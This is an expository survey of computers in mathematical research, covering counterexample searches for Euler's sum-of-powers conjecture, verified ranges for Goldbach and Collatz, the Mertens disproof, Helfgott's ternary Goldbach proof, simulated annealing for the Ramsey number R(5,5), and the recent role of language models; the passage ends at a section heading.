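# Computers as aids to mathematical research, from counterexample searches and proof assistants to language models

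## What computers can settle in mathematics

Computer-assisted mathematics is the use of computers to discover, prove or check mathematical results. Mathematicians have worked this way since the 1950s, first with programs that searched for numbers or proofs, later with software that checks proofs line by line, and most recently with language models, which are AI systems that produce text, code and proofs. Whether a computer can settle a question depends a good deal on the question's logical form.

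### Universal and existential statements

Many famous problems concern universal statements, which claim that every object of some type has a property. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates to a 1742 letter from Christian Goldbach to Leonhard Euler, claims that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. (A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.) For example, 10 = 3 + 7 and 28 = 5 + 23. An existential statement claims that at least one object of some type has a property. "Some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes" is existential, and it is the denial of Goldbach's conjecture. In general, denying that all objects have a property means affirming that at least one lacks it.

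One object can therefore sink a universal statement. Euler's sum-of-powers conjecture, from 1778, implies among other things that four positive fifth powers never add up to a fifth power. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on sums of like powers*, printed a single line of arithmetic against it:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

A reader with a pocket calculator can confirm that both sides equal 61,917,364,224. The numbers in the equation are a counterexample, an object that lacks a property a universal statement claims all such objects have. They are also a witness, an explicit finite object whose relevant property anyone can check by direct calculation.

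Confirming a conjecture in many cases does not prove it. In *A Lock-Free, GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) gives the record for checking Goldbach's conjecture as 4 × 10¹⁸, which Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi reached with clusters of computers over several years. Llorente-Saguer's own program checks every even number up to 10¹³ in about 54 minutes on one graphics card. For each even number n, it tries primes p in increasing order until n − p is also prime. Near 10¹² this takes about 15 tries on average. No even number below 10¹³ needs a prime larger than 3,917, which is the prime needed for 8,342,945,544,436. Since such small primes are enough, it would be odd if the conjecture turned out false, but it remains unproved because infinitely many even numbers lie beyond any limit a computer reaches.

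A pattern can hold in every case a computer checks and still fail later. The logarithmic integral, li(x), is a smooth formula that estimates how many primes lie below x. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, by plusbeauxjours, cites Jan Büthe for the fact that the estimate never falls below the true count up to 10¹⁹, and Kuok Fai Chao and Roger Plymen for a proof that it does fall below it near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. No computer could reach that exception by counting primes.

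A finite check can still be part of a proof if a theorem takes care of everything outside the range. Harald Helfgott's proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, the claim that every odd number from 7 upwards is the sum of three primes, works this way. Helfgott explains the step in *Machine-Assisted Proofs* (2018), by Davenport, Poonen and colleagues, the report of a panel at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. Mathematical analysis, which took nearly all the effort, covers the odd numbers from 10²⁷ up. The odd numbers below 10²⁷ are far too many to test one at a time, so the proof uses a ladder:

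1. A program builds an increasing list of primes that runs past 10²⁷, with no gap between neighbours larger than about 4 × 10¹⁸.
2. Given an odd number n, take the largest prime p on the list that leaves a remainder n − p of at least 4.
3. The remainder is even, and it is small enough to fall in the range where the ordinary Goldbach conjecture has already passed its test. So it is the sum of two primes, and n is the sum of three.

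The check of the even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ is only evidence for Goldbach's conjecture, but the proof of the weak Goldbach conjecture relies on it. Mathematical analysis proves the weak conjecture for every odd number above 10²⁷, which leaves only finitely many cases to settle by computation.

### Finding and checking

Finding an object can take far more computation than checking it. The standard example is factoring a large number, which means finding the primes whose product it is. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a list of factoring challenges. *RSA-896* (Weis 2026) gives its two prime factors, of 135 digits each, which Weis found on 19 September 2026 with Claude, a language model from Anthropic. The answer can be checked by multiplying the factors. They end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product ends in 391, as RSA-896 does. The full multiplication by the school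 method takes 18,225 products of single digits, which would take a person a few days with a pencil and a computer almost no time.

Finding the factors takes much more computation. *Integer Factorization* (2025) reports that RSA-250, a 250-digit number factored in 2020, took 2,700 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. The 240-digit RSA-240 had taken about 1,000 core-years a few months earlier, so ten more digits nearly tripled the computation. Both records used the number field sieve, an algorithm from around 1990 that is far more efficient than trying one divisor after another. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026) reports that the same method was used to factor RSA-896, this time on graphics processors. RSA-896 is named for its length in binary digits, while the other two are named for their length in decimal digits.

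Nobody has proved that factoring must take this much computation. Checking factors is much easier than finding them with the best methods known, but a better method might narrow the gap. While the gap lasts, whoever checks the factors need not trust whoever found them. A bug in the sieve or a language model's mistake could waste a lot of electricity, but neither could make a wrong pair of factors multiply to the right number.

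A search that finds nothing is harder to check because it leaves no object to examine. Llorente-Saguer's archive does not include a certificate for each even number, so anyone who doubts the result has to rerun the computation. Such doubts are reasonable because the first version of the program had two concurrency defects (faults that arise when many threads run at once), and Llorente-Saguer had to correct them and rerun the whole range.

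A counterexample can be hard to verify. Lander and Parkin's five numbers can be checked in one line, but showing that some even number n is not the sum of two primes means ruling out every prime up to n/2, a finite but long task when n has twenty digits. Llorente-Saguer's program stops testing a number after trying primes up to 10⁸, so a number that failed there would need a complete check before anyone could call it a counterexample.

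### Five tasks and what people supply

Bjorn Poonen, a number theorist on the 2018 panel, divided machine assistance into experiments, proofs in which people reduce the problem to cases or a computation, the verification of formal proofs, and the discovery of formal proofs. A slightly different division is useful for asking what people do and what computers do.

| Task | What the computer does | What the human supplies |
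|---|---|---|
| Find an object | It goes through candidates until one has the property wanted. | A person chooses a property that a program can test and a region in which to look. |
| Exhaust cases | It checks every item on a finite list. | A person proves that the list covers every possibility. |
| Compute with guaranteed error bounds | It returns two numbers between which the true value must lie. | A person reduces the theorem to an inequality between numbers. |
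| Derive a proof | It searches for a chain of deductions from axioms to the statement. | A person writes down the axioms and the statement. |
| Check a proof | It confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. | A person writes the steps in a formal language and judges whether the formal statement means what it should. |

A proof by exhaustion must check every case, because one missing case ruins it, whereas a search for an object can stop once it finds one, even if it skipped cases along the way. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours suffice for any map, the hard human part was the argument that checking 1,834 configurations was enough, a number reported in SLMath's *The Promise of Computer-Assisted Mathematics* (2023).

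A computer cannot store the exact value of sin(0.1), because its digits never end. A program for exploratory work rounds the value off, but one whose output will be used in a proof keeps error bounds, which are a lower and an upper limit on the value. It carries both limits through every later step so that rounding cannot put the answer on the wrong side of the inequality.

The software in the last row is a proof assistant, a system in which people write definitions and proofs in a formal language. Its kernel, a small program that users have to trust, checks the proofs. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that a kernel establishes only that a particular formal statement follows from the declared axioms. It does not establish whether that statement captures the problem mathematicians had in mind, or whether the result is new.

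### A short chronology

In 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon reported on the Logic Theory Machine, a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic. John Alan Robinson introduced resolution, a rule of inference suited to machines, in 1965. Lander and Parkin found a counterexample to Euler's sum of powers conjecture by computer in 1966, and Appel and Haken used computers to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976. William McCune's program EQP settled the Robbins problem in algebra in 1996, and Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture on the packing of spheres in 1998. Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner checked the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq in 2005, and Gonthier's team checked the odd order theorem the same way in 2012. Helfgott released his proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture in 2013, and Hales's Flyspeck project finished its formal proof of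 the Kepler conjecture in 2014. SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a formula in true/false variables can be made true, settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem in 2016 and found the fifth Schur number in 2017, according to *A Brief History of Computer-Assisted Mathematics*.

Machine learning entered mathematical research in about 2016, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues used it in knot theory, and Adam Wagner used it to find counterexamples in graph theory. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level in 2025. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and in July Levent Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture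 with Claude. Alpöge, P. Voinov and S. Reynolds-Haertle announced twelve new orders of Hadamard matrix in August, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

### What a language model is

Liu defines a large language model as a machine that predicts the next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A surrounding program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Mathematically, the model is a function from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary. Its behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts over huge quantities of text to improve the predictions.

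In Lander and Parkin's search, the programmer decided which sums to try and in what order, so anyone who reads the program can tell why it tried one sum before another. EQP was more flexible, but a person still wrote the rules by which it combined equations. A language model's arithmetic is as mechanical as any other program's, but the model picks the next lemma to attempt by a rule that comes from training and that nobody wrote down. Its output is also free text rather than an entry from a predefined list of candidates, so the model can produce a definition, a strategy, a program, or nonsense.

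Language models can produce nonsense because predicting the next token does not guarantee truth, and Liu warns that they write just as fluently when they are wrong. Liu also describes the harness, the software around a model that runs the code it writes, looks up papers for it and feeds the results back as text. With a harness, a language model can write a conventional search program and launch it. "Found with AI" may therefore mean that the model had the idea or that it wrote the code for someone else's idea.

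### The question and four tests

Liu draws a sharp line between old and new computer results. In this account, the computer proofs of the twentieth century were more or less brute force, in which the machine proposed no ideas and a human with enough time could have done the same work. Systems with a learned guide have something like intuition, but they search a narrow space that people fixed in advance. Liu thinks the results of the language-model era differ in nature, though exactly where the line falls is debatable. The argument about earlier proofs depends heavily on what counts as "enough time", since the Robbins problem had been open for some sixty years when EQP solved it. It is still right to ask how much of what language models contributed in 2025 and 2026 is new in kind, and how much is the older work done faster.

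Four tests help in judging a computer-assisted result: who supplied the idea, how large the search was, who or what checked the result, and what people learned from it. Jiang and colleagues propose a finer scheme for judging AI results, with six kinds of evidence that include the faithfulness of the formal statement, the human contribution, and originality. The four tests are coarser, but they apply just as well to a computation from 1966.

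The factoring of RSA-896 produced a certain result but taught people next to nothing about prime numbers. The central idea, the sieve, was decades old and human, and the search was enormous. Multiplying the factors confirms the result beyond dispute. People learned that numbers of this size can be factored, which matters to anyone whose encryption relies on a key that short. In the case of the Riemann hypothesis, a proof assistant has confirmed the proof, but mathematicians do not yet understand why the theorem is true. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and predicts an arduous journey to that understanding.

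## Searching for a counterexample one candidate at a time

The simplest way to try to disprove a universal statement by computer is to list the objects it covers and test them one by one until one fails. Lander and Parkin's search for fifth powers worked this way, and was small enough that anyone can count the candidates.

### Eighteen million candidates

A candidate is a set of four positive whole numbers, written in order of size as a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ d. The program adds their fifth powers and looks for the total in a table of fifth powers. Four different numbers can stand in 24 orders with the same sum, so a program that insists on one order does about a 24th of the work. If the total is to be 144⁵, none of the four numbers can exceed 143, and the number of candidates is

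(146 × 145 × 144 × 143) / 24 = 18,163,860.

This was a small computation even in 1966. Lander and Parkin used a CDC 6600, the fastest computer of its day, which managed about three million arithmetic operations a second. In *Intuition behind counterexample of Euler's sum of powers conjecture* (2019), a thread on the mathematics question-and-answer site MathOverflow, Reid Barton guesses that a plain program would have finished in under an hour. Hayes (2014), in *Four Fifths = A Fifth*, repeated the search on a laptop with a few lines of Python and found the answer in about 30 seconds. A quicker table lookup suggested by a reader cut that to 8 seconds.

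The figure of 18 million owes something to hindsight, since nobody in 1966 knew that 144 was the place to stop. The announcement by Lander and Parkin has only the words "direct search" on the method. A fuller account followed in Lander and Parkin's *A counterexample to Euler's sum of powers conjecture* (1967), and Aaron Meyerowitz summarises it in the MathOverflow thread. They were looking for fifth powers that equal a sum of up to six fifth powers, and they counted only primitive solutions, those whose numbers have no common factor. The search had three stages:

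1. With six terms and totals up to 100⁵, they found ten primitive solutions, two of which needed only five terms.
2. With five terms and totals up to 250⁵, they found three more. They allowed zero as a term, so a sum of four fifth powers could turn up here, and the equation with 144⁵ did.
3. With four terms and totals up to 750⁵, they found nothing else new.

There are about 8.5 billion sets of five numbers from 0 to 249, and about 13 billion sets of four numbers from 1 to 749. Checking that many sets one by one would have taken the CDC 6600 hours, which is long but possible. Michael Lugo, in the same thread, takes the words "direct search" as a sign that Lander and Parkin did nothing fancy. Whatever their method, they found the counterexample to Euler's conjecture as a by-product of a wider survey, and they had to give the machine only an equation and a range.

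Closeness is no guide in a search like this. Hayes gives a near miss:

30⁵ + 69⁵ + 82⁵ + 86⁵ = 9,999,999,957

That is 43 short of 100⁵, an error of about four parts in a billion, but it doesn't help locate an exact solution. Later sections cover searches guided by a score, which depend on near misses being informative. Here they aren't, so the program has to try every candidate.

Hayes came to the problem through a misprint. A 1970 paper gave the equation with 85 in place of 84, an error that can be spotted without calculating any fifth powers. Three of the numbers 27, 85, 110 and 133 are odd, so their fifth powers add up to an odd number, but 144⁵ is even.

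### Remainders and stored sums

The parity argument uses remainders on division by 2. The same method with 11 as the divisor removes half of the search. A fifth power can only leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 10 when divided by 11. For example, 2⁵ = 32 leaves 10, and 3⁵ = 243 leaves 1. Of the fifth powers of the numbers from 1 to 143, 13 leave 0, 65 leave 1, and 65 leave 10.

The sum of four fifth powers can leave almost any remainder, but the total must also be a fifth power, so it must leave 0, 1 or 10. If a⁵, b⁵ and c⁵ each leave 1, their sum leaves 3, and adding d⁵ can only give 2, 3 or 4. No choice of d will work, so the program can skip them all. In the true solution the remainders are 1, 10, 0 and 1, which add up to 12 and so leave 1, as 144⁵ does. Of the 18,163,860 candidates, 8,671,520 pass this test.

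Storing sums saves far more. There are only 10,296 pairs a ≤ b of numbers up to 143, so a program can work out every a⁵ + b⁵ in advance and keep the results in a sorted table. Then, for each possible total e⁵ and each pair c ≤ d below e, it computes e⁵ − c⁵ − d⁵ and looks for the result in the table. For the known solution the difference is

144⁵ − 133⁵ − 110⁵ = 4,196,468,331,

and the table has that number under the pair 27 and 84. Programmers call this method meet-in-the-middle, because it builds the equation from both ends.

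| Method | Items to go through up to 144⁵ | Growth when the range doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Every set of four numbers | 18,163,860 | about 16 times |
| Sets of four that pass the test by 11 | 8,671,520 | about 16 times |
| Differences looked up among 10,296 stored sums | 497,640 | about 8 times |

The last column matters more than the middle one. A remainder test cuts the work by the same factor however far the search goes. Storing sums makes the work grow more slowly, so its advantage increases with the range.

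### Sixty years later

Braun (2026), in *The fourth known primitive solution to a⁵ + b⁵ + c⁵ + d⁵ = e⁵*, extended the same search to totals in the millions. Braun's program also stores the sums of two fifth powers in order of size, but it replaces the lookups with two moving pointers. For a given e⁵, one pointer starts at the smallest sum and the other at the largest sum below e⁵. If the two sums add up to too little, the lower pointer moves up a place, and if they add up to too much, the upper pointer moves down. The method misses no solutions, because a small sum that falls short even with the largest remaining partner can be discarded. In Braun's benchmarks it ran ten times as fast as lookups in a hash table, although it examined only 5% fewer candidates. Most of the gain came from reading memory in sequence, which hardware does much faster than reading it in jumps.

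The program uses remainders to shorten the list of sums and to save memory. A sum of two fifth powers leaves 0, 1, 2, 9 or 10 on division by 11. If e⁵ leaves 1, a sum that leaves 9 can be dropped, because its partner would have to leave 3. Dropping such sums saves 19% of the steps on average. Memory is a problem because there are nearly four trillion pairs of numbers up to 2.76 million, far too many for their sums to fit in a machine with 384 gibibytes. Braun therefore sorts the sums into classes by their remainder on division by a number M and loads only two matching classes at a time. If M = 5 and e⁵ is a multiple of 5, for instance, sums that leave 1 can pair only with sums that leave 4. The program has to generate and sort the sums again for each pair of classes. In Braun's tests, this extra work took 6.5% as long as the searching when e ran up to 2 million, but about as long as the searching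 when e ran up to 32 million.

The whole search took 5.4 × 10¹⁸ steps and about 10.5 million processor-hours over nine months. It produced one new primitive solution:

719,115⁵ + 1,331,622⁵ − 1,340,632⁵ + 1,956,213⁵ = 1,956,878⁵

This solution has a negative term, so it does not contradict Euler's conjecture, which concerns positive numbers. The same is true of a solution from 1996. Only two primitive solutions in positive numbers are known, the one from 1966 and one from 2004 with e = 85,359. Braun's search shows that there are no others with e up to 2.76 million.

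A rough count explains why solutions are so rare. There are on the order of N⁵ ways to choose five numbers up to N, and the fifth powers involved are themselves of size N⁵. So the chance of finding a new solution stays about the same each time the range doubles, while the work goes up eightfold even with stored sums. By this estimate there are infinitely many primitive solutions for fifth powers, each taking far more work to find than the last, but nobody knows whether that is true.

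Braun noticed that in three of the four solutions the largest number on the left is very close to e. A program that relied on this pattern could save a great deal of work, but Braun calls the evidence for it far from conclusive. Such a program would have missed the 1966 solution, where the largest number on the left is 133 and e is 144.

Braun's program probably missed no solutions below 2.76 million. It would find any solution with four different terms three times, once for each way of splitting the terms into two pairs, so a single memory error could not hide one. It also found all the previously known solutions, and the number of totals it processed matched the number expected. A fault in the logic common to all three finds could still hide a solution.

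### Theory before search

For fourth powers, Euler's conjecture rules out a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Noam Elkies found a counterexample in 1986 and published it in 1988:

2,682,440⁴ + 15,365,639⁴ + 18,796,760⁴ = 20,615,673⁴

There are more than 10²¹ sets of three numbers up to 20 million, so no computer of the 1980s could have reached this solution by working upwards from 1. According to Science News, Elkies turned the problem into an equivalent form that let him pick out likely candidates, and then needed only a fairly short computer search. A few mathematicians had tried something similar, but they had given up too early or were trying to prove the conjecture.

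A reader's note attached to Lander and Parkin's paper shows what the equivalent form looks like. For every number v, the identity

(85v² + 484v − 313)⁴ + (68v² − 586v + 10)⁴ + (2u)⁴ = (357v² − 204v + 363)⁴

holds, provided that u² = 22030 + 28849v − 56158v² + 36941v³ − 31790v⁴. So Elkies no longer had to find three fourth powers that add up to a fourth. It was enough to find one fraction v for which the right-hand side of the second equation is the square of a fraction. The value v = −31/467 works. Put it into 357v² − 204v + 363, multiply by 467² to clear the denominators, and the result is 82,462,692, which is 4 × 20,615,673. The other terms have the same factor of 4.

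Only about 265,000 fractions have a numerator and denominator of at most 467 in absolute value, compared with 10²¹ candidates for a direct search, although this comparison leaves out the work of finding a curve worth searching. The second equation also defines an elliptic curve, a type of curve on which known fractional solutions can be combined to give new ones. Elkies used this to prove that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which a direct search cannot do.

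Theory had not delivered the smallest solution, however. Roger Frye, then at the computer maker Thinking Machines, took some hints from Elkies on how to shorten the search and ran an exhaustive program at night on the company's Connection Machines. It found

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

and showed that nothing smaller exists. Remainders are powerful here as well. A fourth power leaves 0 or 1 on division by 5, and also on division by 16, so in any primitive solution d is odd and not a multiple of 5, exactly two of a, b and c are even, and exactly two are multiples of 5. By 2000, further searches had shown that Elkies's solution was the seventh smallest. Elkies's curve led to a point that happened to be within reach of theory, and six smaller solutions lay elsewhere.

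Nobody has found a counterexample for exponents above 5. *Euler's Sum of Powers Conjecture*, an entry in Epoch AI's list of open problems, notes that experts expect one to exist, but also that finding one by brute force for a single exponent may not be very interesting. In 1970, the paper with the misprint similarly said that the Lander–Parkin result "does not contribute to the conceptual framework of mathematical activity". That is harsh, since the counterexample stopped people from trying to prove a false conjecture. But it did not explain why fifth powers behave this way, whereas the identity behind Elkies's solution did explain something about fourth powers.

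### Counterexamples too large to reach by counting

George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, for any limit of 2 or more, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 up to that limit have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, while 1 has zero, an even number. Up to 10, five numbers have an odd count and five have an even count, a tie that the conjecture allows. Up to 20, the split is 12 odd and 8 even. Numbers with an odd count continue to make up at least half of the total for a very long time.

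According to Nipissing University's *Computers vs. Proof* (2017), Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that Pólya's conjecture fails somewhere, without identifying a specific number at which it does. His proof gave an estimate of around 1.8 × 10³⁶¹, far beyond the first failure. An explicit counterexample, 906,180,359, was found two years later. The smallest is 906,150,257, where the count of numbers with an even number of prime factors leads by one. Checking every number up to 906 million means factoring about fifty times as many numbers as Lander and Parkin had candidates for 144⁵, which is a small job today but was a very large one in 1958.

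Haselgrove's disproof used the Riemann zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s. Its zeros, the inputs at which it equals 0, control how primes and prime factors are distributed. The relevant zeros found so far have the form ½ + iγ, with γ = 14.13…, 21.02…, 25.01…, and the Riemann hypothesis is the unproven claim that all of them do. The lead of the even side over the odd side, divided by √x, behaves like a sum of waves, one for each zero. Plotted against y = ln x, the waves are regular, and the numbers γ are their frequencies. The even side takes the lead when enough waves peak together.

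The disproof of the Mertens conjecture shows more clearly how this works. Each whole number has a value, which is 0 if the number is divisible by the square of a prime. Otherwise it is +1 if the number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. M(x) is the sum of these values up to x, so M(10) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = −1. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that M(x) always stays between −√x and √x for x above 1. The evidence looked excellent. In tables that now go up to 10¹⁶, the ratio M(x)/√x stays between −0.6 and 0.6 for x above 200.

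Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985. The ratio M(x)/√x is also a sum of waves in y = ln x:

M(x)/√x ≈ a₁ cos(γ₁y + φ₁) + a₂ cos(γ₂y + φ₂) + …

The sizes aₖ and the phases φₖ, which fix where each wave starts, come from the zeta function. If all the waves could peak at once, the sum would exceed any limit, because the sizes add up to infinity. The waves have unrelated frequencies, though, so nobody can expect many of them to peak together at a y that is easy to find. Odlyzko and te Riele went about it in four steps:

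1. They computed the first 2,000 zeros to about 100 decimal places, which gave them the frequency, size and phase of each wave.
2. They picked 70 of the largest waves and asked for a y at which all of them are near a peak. This means that each γₖy + φₖ has to be close to a whole number of full turns.
3. They turned that request into a problem about lattices. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. They chose the vectors so that each combination stands for one value of y and one choice of full turns, and its coordinates measure how far each wave is from its peak. A short vector in the lattice is therefore a y at which all 70 waves are nearly aligned. The lattice reduction algorithm that Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982 finds short vectors quickly.
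4. They added up all 2,000 waves at the y they had found, with weights that fade out the highest frequencies.

The total was more than 1.06. By a theorem that goes back to Albert Ingham, if such a weighted sum takes a certain value at a single y, then for arbitrarily large x the true ratio M(x)/√x either exceeds that value or comes as close to it as one likes. One total above 1 is therefore enough to refute the conjecture. Another y gave a total below −1.009, so the ratio goes below −1 as well as above 1.

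The values of y had 65 digits, and x is e raised to the power y. Such an x has more than 10⁶³ digits, so nobody could compute M(x) by adding up terms. János Pintz showed in 1987 that the conjecture fails for some x below e^(3.21 × 10⁶⁴). Later work has lowered that bound, but nobody has yet identified a specific x at which the conjecture fails.

The disproof is nevertheless easy to check, as a factorization is. Finding y took lattice reduction, because 70 independent waves line up even roughly so rarely that a blind scan would have been hopeless. Given y and the zeros, anyone can check the result by adding up 2,000 cosines. The zeros had to be so precise, and the sum must carry enough digits, because y has 65 digits, and multiplying it by a γ with an error in the 60th decimal place would make the phase meaningless.

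### What a verified range is worth

Computers have checked many open conjectures up to large numbers. They have checked Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸, as the previous section described. The Collatz conjecture claims that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 7, this gives 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. By 2025, David Barina's computations had confirmed the conjecture for every number up to 2⁷¹, about 2.4 × 10²¹.

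Once a program has checked the Collatz conjecture for every number below n, it only needs to show that the sequence starting at n drops below n, so it doesn't have to follow each sequence down to 1. Remainders settle most cases at once. An even number drops in one step. A number of the form 4k + 1 becomes 12k + 4, then 6k + 2, then 3k + 1, which is smaller than 4k + 1 when k is at least 1. A number of the form 16k + 3 falls to 9k + 2 in six steps. That leaves only numbers with remainder 7, 11 or 15 on division by 16, and using larger divisors rules out more of these.

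A counterexample to the Collatz conjecture might not be recognisable. If a number's path entered a loop other than 4, 2, 1, anyone could verify the counterexample by following the loop. But if the path grew without bound, the program would keep running, and no finite calculation along the path could distinguish the number from one whose path comes down later.

A verified range is stronger evidence for some conjectures than for others. For Goldbach's conjecture, larger even numbers generally have more ways to be a sum of two primes. The number 10 has two, 3 + 7 and 5 + 5, while the usual estimate gives an even number near 4 × 10¹⁸ more than 10¹⁵. A first failure beyond that point would require all of those sums to be missing, which becomes less believable as the numbers grow. The Mertens conjecture has no such advantage. Its waves are functions of y = ln x, so checking every x up to 10¹⁶ covers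 only y from 0 to 37. Odlyzko and te Riele found their alignments at values of y near 10⁶⁴, so the tables had covered almost none of that range. It was only by luck that Pólya's conjecture failed as early as y = 20.6.

Verified ranges have a second use, as premises in proofs. Suppose the Collatz procedure had another loop, with some number of tripling steps, t, and some number of halvings, h. Going round once brings a number back to itself, so the triplings and halvings must cancel. Each odd number n in the loop gets multiplied by 3 + 1/n, and this gives

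2ʰ = 3ᵗ × (a product of t factors of the form 1 + 1/(3n)).

Every n in the loop is larger than 2⁷¹, since computers have verified that all smaller numbers go to 1. Each factor is then barely above 1, so 2ʰ must be very slightly larger than 3ᵗ. Powers of 2 and 3 come that close only when the exponents are huge, so any other loop has well over a hundred billion steps. Checking numbers beyond 2⁷¹ can raise this bound.

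Helfgott's proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture uses a ladder of primes to avoid checking odd numbers one at a time. The analytic part of the proof covers odd numbers above 10²⁷, which leaves about 5 × 10²⁶ below. Even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ had already been checked to be sums of two primes, so the primes in the ladder can be up to 4 × 10¹⁸ apart, and some 250 million of them are enough. If the even numbers had been checked only up to 10¹³, the ladder would have needed 10¹⁴ primes.

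Helfgott and David Platt built a far longer ladder than the proof needs, up to 8.875 × 10³⁰, using more than two trillion primes. This was feasible because they used primes of the form k × 2ᵐ + 1, with k smaller than 2ᵐ. Such a number p is prime if a^((p−1)/2) + 1 is a multiple of p for some whole number a. A computer finds such an a in a moment, and anyone can then confirm that p is prime by repeating the calculation with that a.

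The analysis above 10²⁷ also relies on a finite check of where the zeros of Dirichlet L-functions lie. These functions are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Under the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when Helfgott wrote, all their relevant zeros lie on one line. Platt had checked this up to a certain height for every such function with modulus (the step between terms of the sequence) up to 400,000. Helfgott arranged the estimates so that the proof needs no information about zeros outside the region Platt had covered.

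## Guided search for examples, formulas and conjectures

In Lander and Parkin's search for fifth powers, near misses did not help locate a solution. In many other problems, a candidate that almost works tends to have neighbours that also almost work, and a program can move from one to the next. The program scores a candidate, changes it slightly, and keeps or rejects the change according to the new score. A guided search checks only a tiny part of the search space, so it can find an example but cannot show that none exists.

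### Simulated annealing and the number R(5,5)

The Ramsey number R(5,5) is the smallest number of party guests that guarantees five who all know each other or five who are all strangers. For three people, the number is six. Mathematicians draw a point for each guest and an edge between every two points, red for acquaintances and blue for strangers. A colouring of n points in which no five points have all ten edges in one colour proves that R(5,5) is greater than n. Exoo (1989), in *A lower bound for r(5, 5)*, described such a colouring of 42 points, which gives a lower bound of 43. Nobody has improved on that bound, and *R(5,5) ≤ 46* (2024) proves the best known upper bound.

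There are 861 edges between 42 points, so there are 2⁸⁶¹ ways to colour them with two colours, or about 10²⁵⁹. More than 10²⁰⁷ remain even if colourings that differ only in how the points are numbered are counted as one. That is far too many to check, and guessing at random is no better. The 42 points contain 850,668 groups of five, and in a random colouring each group has a 1 in 512 chance that all its edges are the same colour. A random colouring therefore has about 1,660 such groups on average, and the search is for a colouring with none.

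The number of bad groups makes a good score. Simulated annealing uses it as follows:

1. Start with any colouring, and set a number T, the temperature, fairly high.
2. Pick an edge at random and work out how the score would change if the edge switched colour. Only 9,880 groups contain both ends of the edge, so the program need not recount the rest.
3. If the score would fall or stay the same, switch the edge.
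4. If the score would rise by d, switch the edge with probability e^(−d/T).
5. Lower T slightly and return to step 2.

At T = 1, the program accepts a switch that adds two bad groups about 14% of the time. At T = 0.2, it accepts one about once in 22,000 tries. A program that accepted only improvements would soon get stuck at a local optimum, a colouring that no single switch improves, even though far better colourings exist. Accepting some bad moves early lets the program escape. The name simulated annealing comes from metalworking, in which slow cooling lets atoms settle into an orderly arrangement. *Solving maximum cut problems by simulated annealing* (2015) credits the method to Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi and, independently, to Černý. The paper's plain version of the method beat the best known solutions on 40 of 89 standard test problems within minutes.

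McKay and Radziszowski (1997), in *Subgraph Counting Identities and Ramsey Numbers*, list simulated annealing as the method behind the 1989 bound. The finished colouring is regular. Ge, Jayasooriya and colleagues (2022) explain in *Study of Exoo's Lower Bound for Ramsey number R(5,5)* that it comes from 43 points on a circle, numbered 0 to 42, with the colour of each edge depending only on the distance between its ends. Edges of distance 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 15, 17 and 19 are blue, and the others are red. This colouring has no set of five points joined entirely by blue edges and exactly 43 sets joined entirely by red edges, which are {4, 5, 6, 26, 27} and its rotations.

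Deleting point 0 destroys five of the red groups and leaves 38. Switching the edge between 4 and 5 to blue destroys three more. Exoo's colouring switches sixteen edges in all, which removes every red group without creating a blue one. The score never rises, whatever the order of the switches, so a search from this starting point need not accept a bad move. It still has to find the right sixteen edges out of 861, and there are about 4 × 10³³ possible choices.

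Exoo used a computer to check for blue groups. Ge and colleagues replaced this check with a proof by hand, so people can follow every step, but the proof does not show why 43 should be the limit.

Exoo later wrote a program that needs no symmetric start. It takes a random graph on 30 points, anneals it until no bad groups remain, adds a point at random, and repeats until it reaches 42 points. McKay and Radziszowski ran it on many computers and collected 5,812 colourings, all among the 656 they already had. None of the 656 extends to 43 points, and all three researchers conjecture that R(5,5) is exactly 43. McKay and Radziszowski also conjecture that the list of 656 is complete, but Exoo did not share that conjecture. If the list lacked just two colourings and the program picked uniformly at random, its chance of missing both would be less than one in a million. McKay and Radziszowski admit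 that uniform picking is unlikely, and this is a real weakness, since the program could miss a colouring that is hard to reach by annealing no matter how many times it ran.

### Learning from the best attempts

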